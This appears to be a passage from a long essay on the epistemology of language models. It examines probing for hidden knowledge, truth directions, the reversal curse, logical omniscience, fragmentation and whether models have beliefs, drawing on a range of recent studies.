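Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The external score ranks "Adams" above all three wrong names but "J. Adams" above only "Davis", so K = 4/6, or about 0.67. The internal score ranks all six pairs correctly, so K = 1. The relative gap is 50%, because 1 is 50% larger than 4/6.

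The gap in this example comes from phrasing. The model seldom writes "J. Adams", but the two forms of the name add up to 0.55, well above any other answer. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately count such cases against the model, because they think someone who fully knows where the Empire State Building is should recognise both "NYC" and "New York City".

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, asking whom a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model grade them. They added the answer from the key if it was not among the samples.

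The probe gave a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, but it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score throughout, and Llama's gap is small mainly because P(True) worked so well for that model. A tester who had looked only at the probability of producing each answer would have found much more "hidden" knowledge in Llama.

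For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2% if we count only the questions where the model also gave the answer in the key a probability below 1%. Training experiments by Yang and colleagues had already suggested that 128 replies are too few to show that a model lacks a fact, and these results suggest that even 1,000 may be too few.

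However, the probe often failed to identify the correct answer. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%, so the probe would still have ranked a wrong answer first on about two thirds of the questions.

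### Why a correct ranking is not enough

The internal scores in the example rank both forms of Adams's name above the other authors' names, but only narrowly, with "Adams" at 0.34 and "Davis" at 0.30. K ignores the size of these differences, so it would be 1 whether the model had practically excluded the other three authors or barely preferred Adams to them. By the possible-worlds definition, the model could have knowledge only if it had practically excluded them.

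The study includes a real case with the same feature, involving the Volvo B58, which is a bus, and a BMW engine also called the B58. Asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of producing them ordered only three of the eight pairs correctly, while ranking them by the probe's scores ordered all eight correctly. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. A threshold that accepted both correct answers and excluded "BMW Group" would have to lie between 0.065 and 0.080, and nobody would choose such a threshold without already having the answer.

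Like the WikiProfile tests, K doesn't show whether the answer depends on the facts. The model trained on the careless website could get K = 1 on the one novel Adams really wrote.

A measure closer to E would show which possibilities remain. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) use three labels like those of Li and colleagues, but apply them to what a model has learned in training. Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, where "neither" means that the model has too little support for either the statement or its negation. They then use a statistical method called conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The classification is confident if the set has one label and unresolved if it has two or three.

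A study of 16 open models found that the signal for "neither" was distinct from those for "true" and "false". But the "neither" examples used invented names, as in "the city of Staakess is in Marbate", so a probe could pass by detecting unfamiliar names. A harder and more useful test would use a familiar novel whose author the model can't identify.

### What a probe has learned

When a probe gives the right answer, the information may come from the model or from the probe's own training. An engineer who trained a probe on a list of novels and their authors, then tested it on the same novels, would learn nothing about the model. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by training on 2,000 questions that didn't overlap with the test facts, so the probe could not have learned in training who wrote the books in the test. Training on half as many questions made little difference.

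The probe could still have learned clues unrelated to authorship. Its correct examples were the model's most likely answers when they matched the answer key exactly, while its wrong examples were sampled at a high temperature. The correct answers added to the test also came from the key, so some of the probe's success might reflect how the key writes names. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how strong such clues can be. When small models wrote out the conclusions of arguments, a classifier that used only ten surface features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so their errors were visible in the text. Short names offer fewer clues than whole sentences, but the same check would be worth running on them.

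Probes can also succeed because of ordinary associations between words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated well-known probing experiments with static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words each word tends to appear near. No network processes the text. These lists explained 50–59% of the variation in the coordinates of places and 42–57% of the variation in the years when historical figures died. Probes on Llama 2 explained 88–91%. But much of their advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and all the methods ordered items poorly within a country or century.

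The possible-worlds account doesn't depend on whether the information in a model's hidden states counts as a "world model". If the words around a novelist's name reliably differ with the century the novelist lived in, hidden states that reflect those words rule out the wrong centuries. They may still leave open every decade in the right one. A high score on a probe shows that the states rule out some possibilities, but the tester still has to find out how many.

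### Truth probes and four requirements

Some probes aim to detect whether a statement on any topic is true. If one worked reliably, a tester could give the model "Adams wrote this novel" and use the probe to tell whether that is true without an answer key. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that the hidden states of large models separate simple true statements from false ones along a line, now called a truth direction, and that the separation was clearer in larger models.

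*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for treating a model's internal representation as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The requirements help in judging what a probe has found, though whether a state that met all four would be a belief is a separate question.

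Accuracy means that the probe is mostly right about facts that the model should have. This is a weak requirement by itself, because other properties coincide with truth on any practical set of test statements. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include "most Westerners believe it" and "anyone can check it online". With the novels, a probe trained only on correctly credited books can't distinguish "Adams wrote it" from "websites credit it to Adams", and would be wrong about the other nineteen.

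*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies an extreme form of this problem. If researchers fit a probe only on cases where the model complies with its instructions, the truth and the prescribed answer can be so closely linked that the data fit both equally well. Separating them requires cases where the two differ, not more cases of the same kind. In one earlier experiment of that kind, which *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites, researchers explicitly told the model to deceive, and the probes tracked the answer it was instructed to give rather than the truth.

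Coherence means that a probe's verdicts are consistent with one another. A probe that marks "Adams wrote it" as true should mark "Adams did not write it" as false, and rewording a statement shouldn't change the verdict. Early truth probes failed badly at this. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that one type of probe fell from over 80% accuracy on common facts to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences, even when it had been trained on some other negations.

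But coherence alone is also too weak. If we marked every statement by whether it is true in a possible world where Clark wrote the novel, the marks would be perfectly coherent but wrong about who actually wrote it.

Uniformity means that one way of reading the hidden states works for many subjects, and the evidence for it conflicts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and transferred poorly, but *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements transferred well to logically transformed statements and short question answering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that some truth directions are general and others apply to only one domain, which could reconcile such results. It also cites work in which probes trained on one set of statements lost about 25%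 of their accuracy elsewhere, while training on more than 40 sets gave much better transfer.

The definition of knowledge doesn't require a model to represent facts the same way across subjects. A model could know facts about novels and about chess even if its hidden states represented the two quite differently. But a tester does need the representations to be similar, because without an answer key for a subject, the only reason to trust a probe on it is that the probe has worked on other subjects.

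### Testing use by intervention

The fourth requirement, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. A probe alone can't establish this, because a hidden state may contain information that the rest of the computation doesn't use. Researchers therefore change the state and see how the output changes. In one such test, they ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true, shift its hidden states along the supposed truth direction, and check whether it becomes more likely to answer "False".

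Li and colleagues had already run a test of this kind on their beakers. Two texts started from the same situation, but one emptied the first beaker and the other emptied the second. They replaced the first text's hidden states for the second beaker with those from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75% of the instructions that T5 generated after the swap were consistent with both being empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 58%, compared with 20% and 16%. The hidden states evidently affected what the models wrote, in the direction expected from the probes' labels.

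Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, applied the method to facts stored in the weights. They asked which continent a country is in and recorded the hidden state at the end of the question. Using six countries, they estimated the part of the state that distinguishes Africa, Asia and Europe, which they call content. They then took the difference between the states for two countries, such as Kenya and China, removed the content, and treated most of the rest as a marker of which country the question asked about. Flipping this marker makes the state for Kenya more like the state for China. They also made random changes of the same size, to check that any effect didn't come merely from disturbing the state.

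In Qwen 2.5 3B, the marker was readable in early layers, but flipping it there had no detectable effect. In later layers, flipping it changed both the answer and the continent information that the model went on to compute. In a related test with two countries in each question, the last layers depended less on a marker of which country was meant but still depended on the content. The pattern did not hold in Llama, which had no sustained run of layers in which changing the marker mattered.

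A probe can succeed at a layer where the information has no effect yet. This matters for explicit knowledge, which requires the model to compute an answer from the information, but not for the question of what information the state carries. An intervention is much better evidence of explicit knowledge than a probe.

### When answers and hidden states disagree

Villuri and colleagues found that a model's internal states can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones even when its answers don't. They asked Qwen3 0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "Yes" every time. A probe of its internal states, trained on arguments of other forms, ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

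Some of this signal came from the conclusions themselves, and the rest depended on the premises. With the premises removed, a probe still reached 82%, possibly because an altered sentence sounds less plausible. A bare "Yes" is a poor record of what a model has computed. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between probes and stated answers when models had to classify whether a request needed outside information or action.

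But the information was also present in the scores that the model's output layer gave to "Yes" and "No". Villuri and colleagues found that the difference between these scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. "Yes" always scored higher, but usually by less when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off by one fixed amount, estimated from other arguments, raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states. In the 4B and 8B versions of the model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from about 8 percentage points to 1.

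Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This is a good objection to any study that compares a probe with a model's bare answers, but it has less force against Gekhman and colleagues. Their measure, K, depends only on the order of the candidates, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it and a badly placed cut-off can't lower it. Their probe also did better than P(True), which is itself an output probability. In addition, Villuri and colleagues tested reasoning from premises in the prompt rather than facts in the weights, which Gekhman and colleagues tested.

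Another reply is that hidden knowledge is recall that depends on context. When Gekhman and colleagues' probe scores "Volvo Buses", that name is already in the context, whereas a model answering on its own has only the question, so the two measurements concern different local states. Having the name in context may help the model recall the fact, much as a passage from Wikipedia does in the WikiProfile tests. On this view, the weights encode the fact, but the state from which the model answers wrongly need not contain any hidden knowledge of it, because the question alone didn't lead the model to compute the right answer.

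A change of context can bring out information that a tester might have thought only a probe could reach. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but when asked to judge that answer, it gave a probability of 0.98 that it was correct. It also gave "BMW Group" 0.98, so its judgements didn't distinguish the two answers. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3 0.6B's score from 50% to about 82% without changing its weights. Villuri and colleagues found that the examples mostly moved the cut-off and left the ranking largely unchanged.

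The reply affects the explanation of the gap more than the conclusion about the weights. Right and wrong candidates appear in the same position, so a candidate's presence doesn't reveal whether it is correct. If the model still ranks correct answers first across many questions, and their wording doesn't reveal which are correct, the weights must contain relevant information. The reply also leaves part of the gap unexplained, because P(True) is also computed with the candidate in context and still ranks answers less well than the probe.

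Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that common probing methods sometimes did worse than simply asking the model. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which truth probes were often better calibrated than outputs when the outputs were uncertain. Neither probes nor answers are more reliable in general, so the tester has to check the particular probe on facts like the ones in dispute.

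A probe can also help explain a disagreement. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect whether a model took a name from its prompt or from its weights. The best scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, while classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67. If a model answers "Clark" after a user has insisted on Clark, a probe like this might show that the name came from the conversation, in which case the answer would be little evidence of what the weights store. The probe would not show that the weights store the right author's name, since Brink and colleagues found that models could draw on the intended source and still be wrong.

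Information that never reaches a chatbot's reply doesn't help a person decide whether to rely on that reply. Someone who claims that the weights contain a fact can cite hidden states as evidence, but should first check the output probabilities and try a more helpful prompt. Both are easier than training a probe on the hidden states, and they avoid the question of what the probe itself has learned.

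## When a model does not know what follows from what it knows

A change of prompt can turn a wrong answer into a right one even when both prompts ask about the same fact. The possible-worlds account has trouble describing this, because a subject that knows a fact must also know everything that follows from it. Suppose that S knows that p, and that q follows from p. Then

E ⊆ p and p ⊆ q,
so E ⊆ q.

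S therefore knows that q. This is closure, and ignoring some possibilities doesn't avoid it, because if E ∩ A ⊆ p and p ⊆ q, then E ∩ A ⊆ q.

A mathematical theorem is true in every possible world, so the proposition it expresses is the set of all worlds. E is a subset of that set whatever information S has, so S knows every theorem without having learned anything. The same is true of the bedside lamp and the printout in the drawer. Logicians call this, together with closure, logical omniscience. All theorems also express the same set. According to *The Problem of Metaphysical Omniscience*, there is therefore, for Lewis, only one necessarily true proposition, which everyone knows.

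### One fact in two directions

"Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" are true in the same worlds, so on the possible-worlds account they express one proposition. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 could name Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Rejecting closure, as Dretske and Nozick do, would not help the account explain this failure, because there is only one proposition to know.

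For their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues invented facts that could not have been in any model's training data, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. They included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The table shows the percentage of new questions the model answered correctly.

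| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The model had not learned the reverse, even partially. Given a description, every size of GPT-3 tested assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set.

The result for real people was less extreme. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it named the child in 33% of those pairs, even though one correct reply in ten attempts was enough to count. Developers may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which would account for some of the gap. But the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at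 naming the parent than the child.

The usual explanation is that language models learn from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence of the form "A is B" directly trains a model to predict B after A, but not A after B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argued that the problem would remain even if a model were trained on the entire internet, because many facts are rare. They proposed training on reversed text as well.

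Ordinary training on new facts still has this effect. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), models trained to predict the next token scored close to zero on reversed questions about facts they had seen in one direction only. Training the models to fill in hidden words in the training sentences raised the scores to between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and the facts. The scores fell back to zero if the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asked for. The strongest commercial models have only the milder version of the problem that Calderon and colleagues measured.

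In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" together with sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The added sentences rule out no possibility about who is married to whom, yet they raised the model's success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%. Ma and colleagues also proved, for a very simple network, that training on the facts in one direction leaves all the candidate names tied when the question is reversed, and that adding these sentences puts the correct name ahead.

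### What three days of computing found

*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reported that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about a body of data cannot, on most random inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs.

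The model learned nothing from the run, according to the possible-worlds definition. The theorem is true in every possible world, so the model already knew it on the first day, as did everyone who had been trying to prove it. The definition also implies that nobody could have considered it possible that the conjecture was false, because it is false in no possible world.

The definition also makes it hard to explain why anyone would pay for the run. Elga and Rayo (2021) illustrate this in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* with a story about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but he has carelessly left the answer on a note nearby. It is clearly reasonable for Watson to look at the note. But standard decision theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, which implies that Watson is already certain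 of the answer and would be wasting effort by looking.

### Learning about sentences

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepted that everyone knows the one necessary proposition. In his view, people lack information about words, because they may not know that a particular sentence expresses that proposition. This information can be new to them, since the sentence could have meant something else. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives an everyday example of such ignorance. Someone walking about in a T-shirt may say "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" while being sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius. The two temperatures are the same, so the speaker's ignorance is about how the Fahrenheit scale works.

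Missing information about words explains some failures of language models. If a model names Anne Brontë as a novel's author but denies that Acton Bell wrote it, it may lack the information that "Acton Bell" was her pen name. This doesn't explain the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so they have whatever information about words the reversal requires.

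It also does not explain the proof, for a reason that Stalnaker saw. Suppose a model knows that the sentences "S" and "If S, then T" are true, and that whenever two sentences of those forms are true, the second part of the conditional is true too. Then "T" is true in every world the model leaves open, so the model knows that "T" is true. The same reasoning applies to each later line of a proof. Closure therefore holds for knowledge about sentences too, and a model that knew only the axioms and the rules would already know, of every sentence it could prove, that the sentence is true.

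### Separate bodies of information

Stalnaker's second step was to stop assuming that a subject has a single set E. Lewis had described believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Each belief guided his thinking on some occasions, but no possible world fits all three. On the view now called fragmentation, a subject has several bodies of information, each available for different tasks or questions.

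Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a human version of the reversal curse. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Elga and Rayo compare such cases to a telephone directory, which lists every number but is of little use to someone who has a number and wants the name. Hackers in the early 1980s prized directories that had the same listings sorted by number.

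The view replaces E with a set E(c) for each condition c, such as being asked a certain kind of question. The information that p is available in c if E(c) ⊆ p. Elga and Rayo call the full list an access table. They let a row contain false information, but a row that represents knowledge has to include the actual world.

Suppose that either Adams or Baker wrote the novel *North*, and that *North* may or may not have won a certain prize. There are four worlds:

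- w1: Adams wrote it and it won.
- w2: Adams wrote it and it didn't win.
- w3: Baker wrote it and it won.
- w4: Baker wrote it and it didn't win.

The actual world is w1. The model's training text contained "Adams wrote *North*" and, in an unrelated document, "The prize went to *North*", always in that order.

| Condition | Worlds left open | Adams wrote *North* | *North* won | Adams wrote it and it won |
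|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What did Adams write?" | w1, w2 | Available | Not available | Not available |
| "Which novel won the prize?" | w1, w3 | Not available | Available | Not available |
| The model has written out both facts | w1 | Available | Available | Available |

The model has the information that Adams wrote *North* when it answers the first question but not when it answers the second. It may fail when asked which author won the prize, because neither of the first two rows contains the whole answer. Closure fails only when the premises are in different rows. If the model writes out both facts before it answers, both are in its context and it can draw the conclusion.

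These sets differ from the ones the local-state definition gives. The weights store both facts, so together with any of these prompts they leave only w1 open. An access table instead describes which part of that information the model can use.

It is still unclear whether the model knows, without qualification, that Adams wrote *North*. Lewis tentatively suggested that a subject knows whatever any one of its compartments knows, which would mean that the model does. This is lenient in much the same way as counting a fact as encoded after one success. Elga and Rayo think the relation is messier. For belief, they ask whether the table predicts enough of what people would expect from someone with the belief. By a similar standard for knowledge, a model that can say what Adams wrote but not who wrote *North* is a borderline case, and saying which questions it can answer would be more informative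 than insisting on a yes or no.

### Does the index explain the failure?

If every prompt has its own row, an access table only lists successes and failures, as critics of fragmentation have complained. Saying that a model can't answer a prompt because the information isn't available for that prompt only restates the failure. Elga and Rayo reply that the conditions must be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description of what the subject does. A useful table for a language model therefore needs conditions that a tester can identify before seeing the answers, and that let the tester predict how the model will do with other facts.

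In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found such conditions in Pythia, a small model. They trained two copies on invented countries and capitals in two stages. In the first, one copy saw each fact only as a statement, while the other also saw it in four other forms, such as a question and answer. In the second, both copies learned the same new facts, all written as statements like "The capital of X is Y".

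Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When Jang and colleagues wrote the request as a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy got none right and the second got 97.7%, although neither had seen that form in training. Across sixteen forms of request, the first copy succeeded 2% of the time when only the last word matched the training statement and 97% of the time when the last four words did. A table with broad rows for how requests end would therefore predict the result for hundreds of facts, including untested ones.

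Jang and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. When they took the hidden state just before the answer in a successful request and put it into a list request that had failed, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. The first copy had evidently stored the capitals, but the list request had put it into a state from which it couldn't produce them. Earlier practice with requests raised accuracy on the list form to 64%, even when every capital in the practice was wrong. Like the empty sentences in Ma and colleagues' experiment, these false statements about other countries improved access to the facts without supplying them.

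The reversal curse may have a different cause. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states of models that had learned to answer in both directions. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. A probe also found no distinctive step from one to the other, though it could have detected only a linear one. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. If so, training that removes the reversal curse teaches the model the same proposition twice, once in each direction.

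The two experiments would produce similar access tables, but one suggests a single stored fact that some requests fail to reach, and the other suggests two stored copies. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise separates fragmentation from another explanation of why thinkers can't use all their information. The index can predict a failure if its conditions are broad enough, but explaining the failure requires evidence about training or hidden states. Elga and Rayo would probably agree, since they intend their tables to be neutral about the mechanism.

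*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) comes close to testing fragmentation by examining models that give incompatible answers to differently framed questions. For example, a model might rate an event 60% likely and then refuse a bet that would be favourable at that probability. These conflicts were much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker ones, the answers sometimes seemed to come from one underlying estimate that the model converted into different numbers for different questions. Such a model would have one body of information and several unreliable ways of reporting it, so inconsistent answers alone do not show that a model is fragmented.

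### Omniscience within a fragment

Fragmentation handles the prize example well because the two facts start out in separate fragments, but it handles the proof less well. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) point out that each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so closure holds inside it. If a single fragment contains the premises of a proof and the rules of inference, it also contains the conclusion, however long the proof is. Two premises and a few simple rules can generate theorems that no human could follow.

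A defender could say that the premises and rules are never in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang reply that a mind so finely divided might fail to draw even the most obvious conclusions, and people are not like that. The defence is even less plausible for a language model, because a developer can put all the axioms and rules into one prompt. The model will then usually draw the obvious conclusions but may still need days to find a proof.

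Elga and Rayo give a subtler version, in which each row contains only the logical information that is obvious from the sentences the subject is attending to. In another of their stories, Moriarty offers Watson a bet on a long sentence that is a contradiction, though not an obvious one. Watson works through it piece by piece. When he attends to "it is sunny and not windy", for instance, he gains the information that this part is true exactly when it is sunny and it isn't windy. He adds this to the information he already has and moves on to the next part. By the end, his information rules out the whole sentence, and he declines the bet.

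This is a good description of a model that writes out its reasoning. Each line it adds introduces new sentences, and on the third day the last of them completed the proof. But Bjerring and Tang argue that the old problem returns if the subject also knows a rule in its general form, such as "whenever 'A and B' is true, 'A' is true". A row that contains the general rule and the information that certain sentences are instances of it already contains every consequence of applying it. Elga and Rayo would have to deny that any row contains such rules, although first-year logic students learn them and any current chatbot can recite them. They might answer that reciting a rule is different from applying it to each new sentence. That seems right, but then what is missing is the work of applying the rule, which no set of possible worlds represents.

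Schwarz also objects that dividing information into fragments doesn't explain why people can often put two or three facts together but not seven or eight. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with the digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew each step but gained the ability to use them together, so Schwarz regards the hard cases as failures to access information rather than a lack of it.

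### Awareness and impossible worlds

Another approach keeps a single E but adds a second condition. In the logic of awareness, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in the 1980s, a subject explicitly knows something if it is true throughout E and the subject is aware of it. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont 2018) gives the example of someone who has never heard of quantum computers and so can't know that they either are or are not faster than ordinary ones, even though this is a logical truth.

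Awareness attaches to sentences or concepts, so it can distinguish statements that are true in the same worlds. A model could be aware of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" but not of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise." But asking "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer Tom Cruise's mother?" or "Is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture true?" makes the model aware of the sentence it is asked about. Since the conjecture is true throughout E, this has the awkward result that the model would explicitly know it as soon as a user asked.

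Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, use a geometry exam to show the same flaw. Two students must say whether an angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned the facts they need, but one doesn't think of the exterior angle theorem. Because the exam question mentions the answer, this student is aware of it and, by the original definition, explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees without being able to work it out. To fix this, Kubono and Tojo treat two worlds as indistinguishable if they differ only in matters the subject isn't aware of. The student who doesn't think of the theorem then can't tell the actual world from one where an intermediate step fails, or that second world from one where the angle isn't 30 degrees.

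The remedy works because their model includes worlds in which a fact of geometry is false. They justify this by not building geometry into their logic, but to a mathematician such worlds are impossible. They also set aside cases like a chess player who overlooks a checkmate because there are too many moves to search. A proof that took three days to find looks much more like the overlooked checkmate than the forgotten theorem.

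Other philosophers openly add impossible worlds to E, an idea Hintikka defended in 1975. If E contains a world where the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is false, the model doesn't know the conjecture, and it learns something from the proof, which removes that world. Likewise, if E contains a world where Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother but Cruise isn't her son, the model can know that she is his mother without knowing that he is her son.

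It is hard to say which impossible worlds to include. If any collection of sentences counts as a world, a subject could know that it is sunny and windy without knowing that it is sunny, but if impossible worlds have to obey all the simple rules of logic, most of them are ruled out and closure returns. Schwarz considers a chess player who blunders into checkmate. The impossible world that explains the blunder might be one where the opponent's bishop can't make the fatal move, or where the move isn't a threat, but the player knew that the bishop could make the move and what would follow. The same problem arises for GPT-4 and Mary Lee Pfeiffer. An analyst can always choose impossible worlds to match the answers a model has given, but can't use them to predict its next answer without already knowing which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

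### What the model can compute

The remaining reply makes reasoning part of the definition of knowledge. On the algorithmic account, a subject explicitly knows a statement if its procedure for answering questions is sound and returns "Yes" for that statement. If the definition also limits the amount of computation, it fits the proof directly. The research system's procedure returned "?" for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a limit of one day, and "Yes" with a limit of three days.

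Closure no longer holds automatically, since a model may reach p within the limit but need more time to get from p to q. Reversed questions can also differ from direct ones, because the procedure receives a sentence or question, not a set of worlds. A model that can't go straight from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son might list famous actors and check who each one's mother is, like someone reading through a telephone directory to find whose number they have. This would be slow, but it may be one reason why thinking narrows the gap between the two directions.

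A time limit also helps with a difficulty that Elga and Rayo raise for other theories. A sensible subject should respect obvious consequences, but a long chain of obvious inferences can lead to a conclusion that isn't obvious. If knowing each statement in the chain meant knowing the next, the subject would know the last as soon as it knew the first. If instead a subject who knows a statement within t steps knows its obvious consequences within t + 1, the hundredth consequence takes up to t + 100 steps. The subject can then be competent at every inference and still not have reached the conclusion.

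When a statement is a theorem, "Yes" is always a sound answer, even when it is a guess. Consider a program that returns "Yes" for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and "?" for everything else. It is sound because it never gives a wrong answer, but its programmer may have picked the conjecture by tossing a coin. As with the broken calculator, the procedure must also be one that would have been right about other conjectures, including false ones. A system that returns "Yes" only after a reliable program has checked a complete proof meets this standard. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean had certified the conjecture's proof.

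A claim that a model knows something is then incomplete until someone says how much computation the model is allowed. A limit of a few seconds suits a question about who wrote a novel, because people who ask one expect an immediate reply, but no single limit suits mathematics. With unlimited time, a program that only tried every possible proof in order would eventually prove any theorem, yet few people would say it knew the theorem before it started.

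The limit also affects what the model knows after the run. The proof is available in the system's files and in any context that includes it, but finding it did not change the model's weights. Unless the developer trains the model on the proof, the same model in a new conversation, without the file, a search tool or another three days to work, is in the same position as when the run began.

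## Whether knowing requires belief, and whether models have beliefs

The containment definition allows the switch of a bedside lamp to know that the lamp is off, though nobody supposes that a switch believes anything. Most philosophers would say the definition leaves something out. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, describe it as almost universally accepted that knowing something involves believing it. Timothy Williamson, who defends safety, treats knowledge as a mental state in its own right rather than as belief that meets further conditions. Both views imply that something must have a mind to know anything.

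A sceptic about language models can turn this into a short argument:

1. A subject knows that p only if it believes that p.
2. Language models have no beliefs.
3. Therefore, language models know nothing.

An enthusiast can accept that knowing requires belief and argue that, since models know that Paris is the capital of France, they must also believe it. Hofweber and colleagues object that a model could be a good source of facts without knowing any. Someone can learn which animals live nearby from tracks in the snow, but the snow only carries that information and doesn't know it.

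One reply to the sceptic rejects the first premise, that knowing requires belief. Fagin and colleagues can reject it by stipulation, because they define knowledge as something a designer ascribes to a component. That protects their definition, but people who say that a model knows who wrote a novel usually mean "knows" in the ordinary sense. A few philosophers reject the premise because of cases such as a pupil who is sure they never learned any history, yet gives the right date for one reign after another while thinking each answer is a guess. The pupil seems to know the dates without believing the answers, and a model that has encoded an author's name but gives it a low probability may be in a similar position. But the pupil may instead believe the dates without realising it, and most philosophers have kept the premise. The recent dispute about models is mainly over the second premise,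 that models lack beliefs.

### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world. They then ask whether any of those states are beliefs:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
2. If a developer trains a model only to predict text, the standard for its internal states is how well they help to predict that text.
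3. Therefore, no internal state of such a model is a belief.

They support the first premise by comparing belief with imagination. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. Believing it is a mistake, even if the belief makes you a more confident cook.

The careless website illustrates the second premise. Suppose a model trained on its text represents Adams as the author of all twenty anonymous novels. Nineteen of these representations are false, but by the standard of prediction nothing is wrong with them, because they predict the text perfectly and correcting them would make the predictions worse.

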